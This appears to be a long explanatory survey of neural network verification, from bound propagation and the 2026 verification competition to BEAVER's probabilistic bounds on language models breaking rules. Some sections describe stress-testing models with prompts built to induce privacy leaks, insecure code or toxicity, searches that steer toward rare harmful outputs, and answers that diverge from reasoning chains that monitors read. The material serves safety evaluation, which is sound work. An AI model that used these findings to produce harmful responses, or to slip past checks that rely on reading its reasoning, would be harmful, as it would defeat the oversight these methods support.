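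The lower line can be $\alpha z$ for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, because such a line is never above the ReLU. With slopes $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, the example gives $y \ge (\alpha_1 - \alpha_2)\,x$. Equal slopes give a lower bound of 0, which is the true minimum, but slopes of 0 and 1 give only −1. CROWN, published in 2018, is the best-known method of this kind and sets the slopes by a fixed rule. Its successor, α-CROWN, improves them step by step with the same sort of optimization used to train networks.

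The cancellation works only if the program traces every line back to the input before it substitutes any numbers. It has to do this separately for every layer, so a ten-layer network takes 1 + 2 + ... + 10 = 55 layer crossings instead of ten. Each crossing handles a row of coefficients per neuron.

Linear bounds can be loose too. For example, the function $w = |x| - |x - 0.5|$, which needs four ReLUs, has a true maximum of 0.5. The best upper line for $|x|$ is the constant 1, and the best lower line for $|x - 0.5|$ in this calculation is the constant 0, so the tightest bound that any choice of slopes gives is $w \le 1$.

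### Branch-and-bound

When a bound is too loose, a program can split the set of inputs and bound each part separately. In the example, it splits at $x = 0$. On the left half, $\text{ReLU}(x)$ is always 0 and $\text{ReLU}(-x)$ is at most 1, so $y \le 1$. The right half gives the same bound with the two terms swapped. After this split, even interval bounds are enough to prove the claim.

The split also tightens the linear bound on $w$. On the left half, $w = -x - (0.5 - x) = -0.5$. On the right half, $|x| = x$ and $x - 0.5$ is a linear lower bound on $|x - 0.5|$, so $w$ is at most 0.5.

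| Method | Bound on $y$ (true maximum 1) | Bound on $w$ (true maximum 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intervals | 2 | 2 |
| Linear relaxation | 1 | 1 |
| Intervals, split at 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear relaxation, split at 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Branch-and-bound repeats this until it has proved the claim on every part or found an input that violates it. It can split on the inputs themselves when the network has few of them. For images, splitting on a ReLU usually works better, with one part where the ReLU's input is negative and one where it is positive. Once the sign of every ReLU's input is fixed, the network is linear on each part and an exact answer is possible. That makes the method complete, but with $n$ undecided ReLUs there may be $2^n$ parts, more than a billion for $n = 30$. Good bounds reduce this number because a part needs no further splits once its bound proves the claim. β-CROWN reduces the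 computation for each part by including the sign conditions directly in the linear bounds, which avoids solving a separate optimization problem.

### What the hardness result implies

Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in 2017 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies given linear conditions on its inputs and outputs. This is because a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. For the clause "a or b or not c", where each variable is 0 for false or 1 for true, $\text{ReLU}(c - a - b)$ is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. A network can add up such terms for all the clauses, and the total is 0 only if every clause holds. To rule out values between 0 and 1, the network can also add up $x - \text{ReLU}(2x - 1)$ for all the variables, since this term is 0 when $x$ is 0 or 1 and positive in between. An input for which both totals are 0 is a solution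 to the puzzle. Nobody knows a method that solves all such puzzles in time polynomial in their size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

Unless P = NP, this rules out a complete checker that is fast on every network. It does not show that any particular trained network is hard to check, or limit how fast sound but incomplete methods, such as interval propagation, can run. The same 2017 work contained the first properties of ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that give aircraft turn advice to avoid collisions. Some of the original checks took days and others never finished. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools settled all 186 checks in the 2026 competition, with a time limit of 116 seconds per check. Four tools also solved all 100 instances of a benchmark that encodes logic puzzles with up to 100 variables.

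A single bad input is enough to prove a violation, but a branch-and-bound proof of safety must include every subproblem and its bound. Because verification is hard, that list may be enormous for some networks.

### Training a network to be verifiable

How tight a bound is depends on both the network and the method. Suppose both ReLUs in the example have an adjustable weight $a$, so that $y = a|x|$. The interval bound is $2a$. A training procedure that penalizes large interval bounds would reduce $a$. At $a = 0.75$, the interval bound proves $y \le 1.5$ without any splits, but the network outputs 0.75 at $x = 1$, where the correct answer is 1.

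Image classifiers face the same trade-off. One benchmark in the 2026 competition uses six classifiers whose training objective included interval bounds. For changes of up to 8/255 in every pixel value, the smaller CIFAR-10 classifier labels 57.2% of unchanged images correctly and has a certificate for 35.5%. For changes of up to 2/255, the figures are 83.5% and 66.0%.

A wider version of the 2/255 classifier reaches 85.4% ordinary accuracy but only 60.3% certified accuracy. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which combines the methods above, hit its limit of 1,000 seconds per image on 14.3% of the wider network's images and 6.6% of the smaller one's. The true share of robust images is therefore between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider network and between 66.0% and 72.6% for the smaller one, so either network could be more robust.

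### Results of the 2026 competition

The competition has grown quickly. In 2025 it had eight teams and 16 regular benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026 it had 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit.

α,β-CROWN won again on total score. It settled 3,164 instances, or 94%, by proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 92%, followed by PyRAT with 79% and NeuralSAT with 78%. Vibecheck was new, and its developers wrote it in two months with Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code. It received no penalties for wrong answers.

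The 94% depends heavily on the mix of problems. Almost a third of the instances come from one benchmark with very small networks, safeNLP. Without it, α,β-CROWN's share is 91%. Some of the benchmarks show how little size alone predicts difficulty:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances settled by α,β-CROWN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft turn advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
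| Sentence filters (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

The VGG-16 properties cover changes to anywhere from one pixel to all of them. Even a large network can be easy to check when the input region is small. Other properties in the competition concern a controller's stability, a power grid's limits, or whether an output rises when an input rises.

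To measure how much simple methods achieve, Kaulen entered SuperSimple, which looks for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without any splits. It proved 544 properties, about a quarter as many as α,β-CROWN. But it ran without a graphics processor, and the designers of some benchmarks, including CIFAR-100, had removed the images that CROWN alone could certify. The comparison therefore understates what linear relaxation achieves on problems not selected for difficulty.

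The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances, while no other tool reported more than 123. This result needs caution because the benchmark's designers had excluded images for which an attack found a counterexample, so a wrong answer of "proved" was unlikely to be detected.

### Why transformers are harder

Those vision transformers have only two or three layers and use a simpler component in place of standard layer normalization. Even so, they are harder to verify than image classifiers fifty times their size. Much of the difficulty comes from attention. For each position, attention computes a score for every other position by multiplying two lists of numbers, the query and the key. It then applies softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

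To compute the score, the network multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies by fixed weights. In the simplest case, both numbers equal $x$, with $x$ in $[-1, 1]$. Their product $x^2$ can't be negative, but interval arithmetic treats the factors as independent and gives $[-1, 1]$. The standard linear bounds on a product do no better.

Softmax causes a similar loss, because bounding each weight separately leaves out the constraint that the weights add up to 1. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) give an example with three tokens whose weights lie in $[0.5, 0.7]$, $[0.3, 0.5]$ and $[0.2, 0.4]$. From the ranges alone, the first two weights could both be 0.5, so it is unclear whether the first token always gets the most attention. But the three lower limits add up to 1, so the weights must be exactly 0.5,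 0.3 and 0.2, and the first token leads by 0.2.

Language models pose a different problem, because set propagation needs a continuous region of inputs and text consists of separate tokens. The usual solution is to use a region around the tokens' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model. Such a region may contain few or no real sentences besides the original.

In the safeNLP benchmark, for example, one filter is meant to recognize questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, so that a chatbot can answer them truthfully. For each such question, the designers generated variants with the same meaning and drew the smallest box around their embeddings. The property to verify is that the filter labels every point in the box correctly. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 of the benchmark's 1,080 boxes and found a counterexample in each of the other 662. A counterexample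 is a list of 30 numbers, which need not correspond to any sentence a person could type. A new phrasing of the question may also fall outside a certified box. The certificate also does not cover the separate language model that computes the embeddings.

### Circuits with provable guarantees

Verifiers can also check claims about what happens inside a network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find the set of parts, called a *circuit*, that produces a given behaviour. To test a circuit, they usually fix all the other parts at 0 or at their average values and check whether the output stays about the same on a sample of inputs.

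*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* replaces the sample with a verified bound. Its method joins the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. α,β-CROWN then tries to prove that the scores from the two halves differ by at most a chosen tolerance for every input in a neighbourhood of the given images. The search starts with the full network and goes through its components one by one, dropping a component only if the proof succeeds without it. The experiments use small vision networks of the kind found in the competition. The components are single neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the other datasets:

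| Dataset | Sampled circuits that hold over the whole neighbourhood | Average size, sampled and certified | Average time, sampled and certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 | 0.2 s and 2,971 s |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 | 0.3 s and 612 s |
| GTSRB (road signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 | 0.1 s and 991 s |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 | 0.01 s and 180 s |

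All the certified circuits hold over the whole neighbourhood by construction, so the more informative result is that most circuits found by sampling do not. The certified circuits are only slightly larger. Some of the extra size may come from the verifier, since a component has to stay whenever the verifier can't prove that the circuit works without it, even if it does.

Whether a circuit holds also depends on the values at which the network's other parts are fixed. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found using zeros or averages still hold when these values can vary over everything the network can produce in the neighbourhood. The certified versions again reach 100%, but take up to 5,409 seconds per circuit on average.

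Removing one component at a time doesn't always find the smallest circuit. Two components may cancel each other out, so removing either one changes the output but removing both does not. To find out how much smaller a circuit could be, the paper looks for small groups of components whose removal breaks the match with the full network. If removing A breaks it, and removing B and C together breaks it, then every valid circuit contains A and at least one of B and C, so it has at least two components. This argument requires that adding components never makes a valid circuit invalid, which the paper proves under certain conditions. With groups of up to three components, some of the circuits were the same size as the resulting lower bound, which proves they are the smallest possible.

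A certified circuit matches the network's scores to within the tolerance on inputs near the chosen images. Any explanation of what the circuit computes, or why, needs separate evidence.

### Certified findings about attention

Zhang and colleagues apply set propagation to language models. They certify three properties of an attention head, one of the units that carry out attention in parallel: the same tokens keep the highest weights, certain tokens keep at least a given total weight, and the spread of the weights stays within limits. The neighbourhood contains every change of up to $\epsilon$ in each number of the embeddings. They describe the boundaries of their regions with polynomials, so a term such as $x^2$ remains $x^2$, with its correct range of 0 to 1, and the condition that attention weights add up to 1 remains part of the description.

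Zhang and colleagues first revisit a finding about GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. Wang, Variengien and colleagues had identified two heads in its first layer that attend to the earlier occurrence of a repeated name. On 60 new, unmodified prompts, head 0.10 did so every time and head 0.1 did so 36 times. With $\epsilon = 0.0005$, Zhang and colleagues could certify the top token for head 0.10 on all 60 prompts, but for head 0.1 on only one. For head 0.10, the certified share was still 95% at $\epsilon = 0.001$ but fell to 0% at 0.002. They describe the gap between the heads as invisible to inspection of single inputs. That seems too strong, because the counts of 60 and 36 already differ, though certification does show a much wider gap.

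A missing certificate can mean either that the head is unstable or that the bound is loose. To tell these apart, Zhang and colleagues also attacked the models and used the share of cases in which the top token never changed as an upper limit:

| Model and layer | $\epsilon$ | Certified | Upper limit from attacks | Linear relaxation | Intervals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-tiny, second layer | 0.002 | 92.5% | 95.0% | 51.2% | 3.8% |
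| GPT-2 small, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 small, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 0.2% | 26.9% |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 0.8% | 10.7% |

In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the new bounds are almost tight, so the difference between the two heads is probably real. By the second layer, the bounds leave about 30% of cases undecided, and in GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, they leave about half undecided. Computing the bounds for GPT-2 medium takes around 45 minutes per example. Linear relaxation does worse than intervals on GPT-2 because errors multiply when it traces its linear bounds back through softmax.

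For the model's final output, the method certified the next token in 45 of 50 cases when only the 20 most likely tokens counted as competitors. With the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, it certified the next token in 20 of the 50 cases.

Only the first-layer results rest entirely on proven bounds. For deeper layers, Zhang and colleagues approximate the preceding layers with a linear function, estimate its error from samples and multiply that estimate by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. They found no counterexample in 450 tests, which is good evidence that the factor is large enough. But the largest sampled error can be smaller than the true maximum, so the figures for the second layer and the final output are estimates rather than certificates. A proven limit on the error exists, but in a test on a small artificial transformer it was at least 75 times as large as the sampled estimate,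 so using it would probably leave far fewer certified cases.

The neighbourhoods are also very small. Zhang and colleagues measured an $\epsilon$ of 0.001 to 0.002 as 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest replacement of one token by another. No other text lies inside the neighbourhood, so the certificate covers the stability of the calculation around one sentence, not the effect of changing the sentence. To get closer to real changes, they also tested regions that each enclose five paraphrases of the same sentence and are up to 3,500 times as wide. For BERT-tiny's first layer, they could certify a stable top token in 43% to 57% of cases for one head and in 0% to 57% for the other, depending on the set of paraphrases. Both heads had passed every test in the smaller neighbourhoods.

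## Bounding the probability that a language model breaks a rule

The certificates for GPT-2 cover a single run of the network. A whole response depends on many random draws, so the claim to check is a bound on the probability that the response breaks a rule.

### What clean samples show

The simplest method is to draw responses and run the oracle on each one. Suppose that $n$ independent responses to one prompt all pass. If the true failure rate were $r$, this would happen with probability $(1-r)^n$. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions. Its upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which that probability falls to 2.5%:

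$$r_{\max} = 1 - 0.025^{1/n}.$$

For 1,000 responses with no violations, the upper limit is about 0.37%. The earlier calculation gave 0.3% because it assigned the whole 5% error probability to the upper limit, while the two-sided interval assigns half of it to the lower limit.

If none of $n$ responses fails, the upper limit is roughly $3.7/n$, so certifying a failure rate below one in a million for a single prompt takes about 3.7 million responses without a failure. The lower limit stays at 0 until a response fails, and then both limits jump. With one failure in 1,000 responses, the interval runs from 0.0025% to 0.56%.

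Importance sampling needs far fewer samples than plain sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) steers a model's internal activations so that it produces harmful responses more often, samples from this unsafe version, and reweights each response by how likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Plain sampling needs about 37,000 responses, all harmless, to bound the rate below that level. But the estimate from importance sampling has no guarantee. If the original model fails in a way that the unsafe version almost never does, 500 samples will probably miss it.

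### A tree of responses

Sampling ignores something useful. Every time the network runs, it computes the exact probability of every possible next token, and the sampler keeps only the token it draws. BEAVER, the tool from Wadhwa and colleagues, uses all of these probabilities. It keeps a tree of response beginnings, each with the probability that the model's response starts that way, and works as follows:

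1. Start with the empty response, which has probability 1 and is unfinished.
2. Pick the most probable item that is still unsettled.
3. If the item is unfinished, run the network on it once and replace it with its continuations. The probability of each continuation is the item's probability times that of the next token.
4. If the item is finished, run the oracle on it and add its probability to the "passed" or the "failed" total.
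5. Stop when every unsettled item has a probability of at most $\epsilon$, the *tolerance*, or when the budget of network runs is used up.

At any moment, the pass probability $P$ is at least the passed total and at most 1 minus the failed total.

Suppose a prompt asks for somebody's email address. BEAVER has found finished responses without a listed address, with a total probability of 0.60, and finished responses with one, with a total probability of 0.05. The remaining 0.35 belongs to responses that begin "The address". After those words, the probability is 0.7 that the model finishes without a listed address and 0.1 that it finishes with one. The other 0.2 needs further exploration. Multiplying these by 0.35 gives 0.245, 0.035 and 0.07. In the last stage, the 0.07 splits equally between responses with and without a listed address.

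| Stage | Passed | Failed | Unfinished | Bounds on $P$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 to 0.95 |
| After exploring "The address" | 0.845 | 0.085 | 0.07 | 0.845 to 0.915 |
| After exploring the rest | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0 | exactly 0.88 |

Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt *risky* if the upper limit is below 0.9, *safe* if the lower limit is at least 0.9, and *open* otherwise. The prompt is open after the second stage and risky after the third. BEAVER did not need all of the last 0.07 to classify the prompt as risky. Finding further failing responses with a total probability slightly above 0.015 would have brought the upper limit below 0.9.

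The bounds are sound at every stage because each possible response is either already settled or continues exactly one unfinished beginning, and the probability of a beginning equals the total probability of its completions. The upper limit is reached if every unfinished response passes, and the lower limit if they all fail.

The tolerance limits the probability of each unsettled item but not their total, so many small items can leave a wide gap between the bounds. Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that answers a request to list files with a short shell command. The oracle rejects any response that deletes files, changes permissions or touches the password file. With a tolerance of 0.08, BEAVER stops after eight network runs with $P$ between 0.58 and 0.91. Each unsettled item has a probability of at most 0.08, but together they account for the gap of 0.33.

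In the toy example, BEAVER can reject every response that starts with the delete command `rm` at its first token, because such a response fails however it continues. This early check saves three of the eight runs and lowers the upper limit to 0.83, so the prompt is classed as risky instead of open. The shortcut is sound only if no continuation can repair a violation. That clearly holds for a forbidden word, but Wadhwa and colleagues assume it for the rules that detect insecure code. If a later line of code could cancel a match, the upper limit would be too low and a "risky" verdict could be false.

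### What the optimality theorem covers

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that always expanding the most probable unfinished beginning reaches any given tolerance $\epsilon$ in the fewest network runs, among methods that grow the same kind of tree one expansion at a time. Adding a token can't make a beginning more probable, so if a beginning has a probability above $\epsilon$, so does every shorter beginning that leads to it. A method that leaves one of these unexpanded still has an unfinished beginning above $\epsilon$ on that path, so it has not reached the tolerance. Every method must therefore expand all the unfinished beginnings above $\epsilon$, and BEAVER expands only those.

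This also limits the number of runs. The probabilities of different beginnings of the same length add up to at most 1, so fewer than $1/\epsilon$ of them can have a probability above $\epsilon$. For responses of up to 32 tokens and $\epsilon = 0.001$, BEAVER needs fewer than 32,000 runs, although a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than $10^{165}$ responses.

The theorem concerns the tolerance, but users mostly want a verdict, and expanding the most probable item first is not always the fastest way to reach one. Suppose the upper limit is 0.98 and two unfinished items remain, one with probability 0.10 that leads to many harmless phrasings and one with probability 0.09 that is about to end in a violation. Expanding the less probable item first would classify the prompt as risky almost at once. In the experiments, a rule that favours branches near known violations left 122 of 300 secure-code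 prompts undecided for Qwen3-4B, compared with 143 for BEAVER's rule, but it used 30% more runs.

BEAVER can't store 150,000 continuations for every item. It keeps the most likely tokens until they cover 99% of the probability, up to 500 tokens, and counts everything it drops as if it might pass. The bounds stay sound, but the lower bound can never include the dropped probability. This averages 2.4% on the secure-code task, so on a typical prompt BEAVER could not prove a pass probability above 97.6% even if the model never failed. About 150 samples with no failures would support that figure at 95% confidence. With its current settings, BEAVER can find prompts that often lead to failures but cannot rule out rare failures.

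### Results on five models

The November 2026 revision covers five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and three tasks. The privacy task is the Enron address test with 16-token responses. In the secure-code task, the model continues a C or C++ file from just before a line that a benchmark labels insecure. The 32-token continuation fails if it matches one of 64 patterns for insecure code. In the toxicity task, the model completes a provocative sentence in up to 32 tokens, and the response fails if a classifier called Detoxify scores any prefix of it at 0.5 or higher. Each task has 300 prompts, which combine a base request with instructions that push the model to misbehave.

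| Model | Privacy: risky / safe / open | Secure code: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: risky / safe / open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

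The models differ most clearly on toxicity. Averaged over the prompts, the probability of a non-toxic continuation is at most 24% for Llama-3.3-70B and at least 68% for the much smaller Qwen3-4B. On privacy the models are nearly equal. A model can guess an address from a name and the company's usual address pattern, and the oracle can't distinguish a good guess from a memorized address.

Wadhwa and colleagues compare BEAVER with a "sampling verifier", which draws complete responses and adds the exact probability of each new one to the passed or failed total. Its bounds are also deterministic, but it wastes a lot of work drawing repeated responses, which add nothing to the totals. On privacy, the sampling verifier reaches almost the same verdicts as BEAVER but needs 13 times as many network runs. On secure code, BEAVER certifies 1.2 times as many risky prompts with two thirds of the runs.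 On toxicity, BEAVER certifies 7.6 times as many with less than a quarter of the runs. For Gemma-3-12B, it certifies 281 prompts as risky on toxicity, compared with the sampling verifier's 52. Early checking probably explains much of the difference on toxicity, since BEAVER can reject every continuation of an offensive word at once, while the sampling verifier has to draw them one by one.

This comparison does not show that BEAVER is better than ordinary sampling with a confidence interval. If 36 sampled responses all follow the rule, that is enough to put the failure rate below 10% with 95% confidence. At 32 tokens each, those responses take 1,152 network runs. BEAVER averaged 1,139 runs per secure-code prompt and still reached no verdict on 46% of the prompts. For a prompt with a failure rate of 1%, all 36 responses would follow the rule about 70% of the time. A user who trusts the random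 draws would often get a verdict with less computation by sampling, but BEAVER has the advantage of not requiring that trust.

Bounding the probability takes about two minutes for a secure-code or toxicity prompt and 3.5 seconds for a privacy prompt. With 32 prompts running at once, a whole task of 300 prompts takes less than 25 minutes on one high-end graphics processor, or on two processors for the largest model. Running Detoxify takes up 73% of the time on toxicity prompts.

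### Why so many prompts stay open

A smaller tolerance settles more prompts, but slowly. For Qwen3-4B on secure code, Wadhwa and colleagues report:

| Tolerance | Risky / safe / open | Average gap between the limits | Network runs per prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 100 / 24 / 176 | 0.39 | 219 |
| 0.001 | 104 / 53 / 143 | 0.25 | 1,161 |
| 0.0001 | 108 / 93 / 99 | 0.15 | 6,126 |

Most of the newly settled prompts are safe. A few likely failures can prove that a prompt is risky, but proving that one is safe requires finding finished, acceptable responses whose probabilities total 90%, and such responses can be phrased in many ways.

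The sampling settings matter more than the tolerance. The main results use temperature 1, where unlikely tokens keep their full probability. For Qwen3-4B, lowering the temperature to 0.7 and sampling from at most 20 likely tokens per step cuts the number of secure-code prompts that stay open from 144 to 9, while the number of risky prompts only falls from 103 to 102. A developer who always deploys a model with fixed settings can verify those settings directly and with less work, but anyone who downloads the weights can choose other settings.

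If the model always picks the likeliest token, it has only one possible response to each prompt, and that response fails on 85 of the 300 prompts. So at least 18 of the 103 prompts that are risky at temperature 1 get an acceptable response this way, and testing only that response would miss them. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for harmful requests. Four models all refused when they picked the likeliest token, but they gave harmful continuations a probability of 0.004 to 0.211 within a tree of likely responses.

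Although BEAVER adds probabilities exactly, two runs with identical settings disagreed on 3 to 6 of the 300 verdicts because the software that serves the model returns slightly different probabilities each time.

### From one prompt to many

The 300 prompts in each task are a random sample from a larger collection. Wadhwa and colleagues count the risky ones and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of the collection that BEAVER would certify as risky. For Llama-3.3-70B on secure code, 155 risky prompts out of 300 give an interval of 46% to 57%.

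The lower end of this interval, 46%, is a valid lower limit on the true share of risky prompts, but the upper end is not a valid upper limit. Open prompts count as not risky, so the true share can be larger than the share BEAVER certifies but not smaller. For Qwen3-4B on secure code, the interval is 29% to 40%, but another 143 prompts in the sample are open. If all of them were risky, the share would be 82%.

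For every model, at least 42% of the privacy collection and at least 27% of the secure-code collection is risky, at 95% confidence. For toxicity, the lower limits are 14% for Qwen3-4B, 26% for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 83% to 90% for the other three models. The privacy intervals all overlap, so they can't be used to rank the models.

How much these percentages mean depends on the collection of prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues generate the prompts by inserting extra instructions at random into a persona, such as a data-recovery assistant told to fill in missing fields. The 10,000 prompts in the privacy collection combine just 50 requests with variations on a single persona.

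### Answers that depart from the reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and people often judge an answer's safety by reading the chain. Wadhwa and colleagues use BEAVER to test how well this works. For each task, they take 10 prompts and sample 50 chains per prompt from two reasoning models. They then hold each chain fixed and bound the probability that the answer that follows passes the oracle.

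On secure code, Wadhwa and colleagues look at chains whose drafted code passed the oracle. BEAVER certified the answer as risky after 11 of 49 such chains (22%) for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and after 80 of 164 (49%) for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. In the cases they inspected, the draft passed because it stopped before the line where the problem arises. The chain therefore failed to reveal the risk, but the test provides no evidence that the model planned safe code and then wrote something else. With only 10 prompts per task, the percentages could also look quite different on another set.

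On toxicity, chains containing a decision to refuse rarely lead to a risky answer (6 of 103 for the first model and 9 of 301 for the second). But BEAVER could certify the answer as safe after only 45 of the 103 chains and 1 of the 301. Polite refusals are among the hardest answers to certify, even though they are about the safest a chatbot can write. They can take so many forms that each one falls below the tolerance, which keeps the lower limit from reaching 0.9.

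### Searching only for harm

Nazeri and colleagues explore the same kind of tree, but they aim to find harmful responses quickly, even very rare ones. They start with 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to a prompt and compute a "harmful direction", which is the difference between the model's average internal activations on the two sets. Their program then favours beginnings that are probable and whose activations point in this direction. Whenever the oracle labels a beginning harmful, the program adds that beginning's probability to a running total.

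That total is a sound lower limit on the probability of harm, because the harmful branches are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up, and unvisited branches can only add to the total. The limit holds however badly the search goes, though it will be low if the harmful direction turns out to be useless.

For the same reason, the method can show that a prompt is unsafe but never that it is safe. It adds up only harmful responses, so all the responses it hasn't counted might be harmful too, and the upper limit on the probability of harm stays at 1. BEAVER gets its second limit by also counting the acceptable responses.

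The experiments tested three small models on requests for help with dangerous or illegal activities, with a budget of 1,000 tokens per setting. In most settings, plain sampling found no harmful response and gave a lower limit of 0, while the search gave small positive limits, from about $10^{-40}$ to about $10^{-6}$. A positive limit alone is unsurprising, because a language model gives nearly every response some positive probability. The harmful responses the search finds are more useful, because developers can train the model against them.

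These limits can also be very far from the true probability. For one request at temperature 1, a tenth of the sampled responses were harmful. The Clopper–Pearson lower limit was 2.7%, while the search gave a lower limit of about $6 \times 10^{-16}$. The statistical limit was tighter by more than thirteen orders of magnitude, but it has a small chance of being wrong.

Wadhwa and colleagues built their own version of this search and gave it the same budget as BEAVER on 50 prompts per task. On secure code, their version certified 12 and 13 prompts as risky for two models, while BEAVER certified 19 and 18. On toxicity, their version certified 6 and 20, while BEAVER certified 8 and 47. Their version certified no prompts as safe. The test suits BEAVER because a prompt counts as risky only if it fails more than 10% of the time, and Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for much rarer failures.

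### Longer responses, closed models and fallible oracles

BEAVER treats a response as complete once it reaches the cap of 32 tokens, or roughly two dozen English words. A "safe" verdict therefore does not cover anything the model would have written afterwards, or what an agent would do over many steps.

Raising the cap quickly increases the computation needed. Suppose the model gives the most likely token a probability as high as 0.9 at every step. The most probable response then has a probability of about 0.034 after 32 tokens and less than 0.001 after 66. For a 100-token response, a tolerance of 0.001 would leave every complete response unsettled, and the lower limit would stay at 0. A "risky" verdict would still be possible if the violations came early. Lowering the tolerance doesn't help much, since each tenfold reduction requires five to seven times as many network runs.

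BEAVER also needs the probability of each next token, which companies with closed models usually don't provide in full. Developers can verify their own models, and anyone can verify a model with public weights. Outsiders who see only responses have to rely on sampling or estimates. For example, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long responses under an artificial distribution of prompts, without access to the models' probabilities.

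Detoxify, the oracle for toxicity, is itself a neural network that makes mistakes. In an earlier set of runs on 318 toxic prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues varied the score at which a response counts as toxic. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced Llama-3.1-8B's risky prompts from 243 to 201. These counts rest on sound bounds, but each uses a slightly different definition of toxicity. With the usual cutoff of 0.5, an insult that Detoxify scores at 0.3 counts toward the passed total.

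## Proving a small model's accuracy with a compact proof

A *compact proof* bounds a model's average performance over a whole distribution of inputs, whereas BEAVER bounds a probability for one prompt and set propagation covers one neighbourhood of inputs. Checking the proof takes far less computation than running the model on every input. Gross and colleagues introduced the method to find out whether understanding how a model works makes such proofs possible. They chose a task small enough that they could also compute the model's exact accuracy by brute force and compare it with the bounds.

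### A model that finds the largest number

The model takes four numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. There are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences, all equally likely. Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers that differed only in their random seed, each on 384,000 random sequences. The transformers' average accuracy over all possible sequences was 99.92%.

Each transformer has one layer with a single attention head and about 8,300 weights. It has no ReLUs. The calculation follows three paths:

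- The attention path gives each of the four numbers a score, which depends on that number and on the last number in the sequence. Softmax turns the scores into weights.
- The copying path determines what each number would add to the scores of the 64 possible answers if it had all the weight. The model takes the weighted average of these contributions.
- The direct path bypasses attention and adds a contribution from the last number alone.

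The model outputs the answer with the highest total.

Gross and colleagues reverse-engineered one of the models and then measured the same quantities in all 151. Larger numbers get more attention: raising a number by 1 raises its attention score by 1.236 on average, which multiplies its weight relative to the other numbers by 3.44 because softmax exponentiates the scores. In the sequence 12, 50, 48, 7, the number 50 therefore gets about 92% of the attention and 48 gets almost all the rest. The copying path then scores the answer that equals the attended number about 22 points above the average of the other answers.

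The other parts matter little. The direct path contributes about 2.5 points. Removing the effect of position on the attention scores barely changes the average accuracy. Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but only 2,401 sequences consist entirely of such numbers.

The hardest sequences have several numbers just below the largest. In a sequence with one 40 and three 39s, the 40 gets only 53% of the attention, and its lead over 39 shrinks to about 1.5 points, which is small enough for the direct path to reverse.

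### A program and an argument

The proof has two parts. One is a program $C$ that takes a model's weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are:

$$C(M') \le \text{accuracy}(M') \quad \text{for every model } M' \text{ of this shape.}$$

Running $C$ on a model then gives a proven bound for that model, if we ignore rounding errors in computer arithmetic. The researchers wrote the argument once, on paper, and used it for all 151 models.

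The argument holds for any weights, so the bound is valid even if the researchers have misunderstood the model. At worst, a wrong explanation makes the bound too low to be useful. For example, if one of the 151 models had learned to attend to smaller numbers, a program designed around attention to larger numbers would return a low but valid bound for it.

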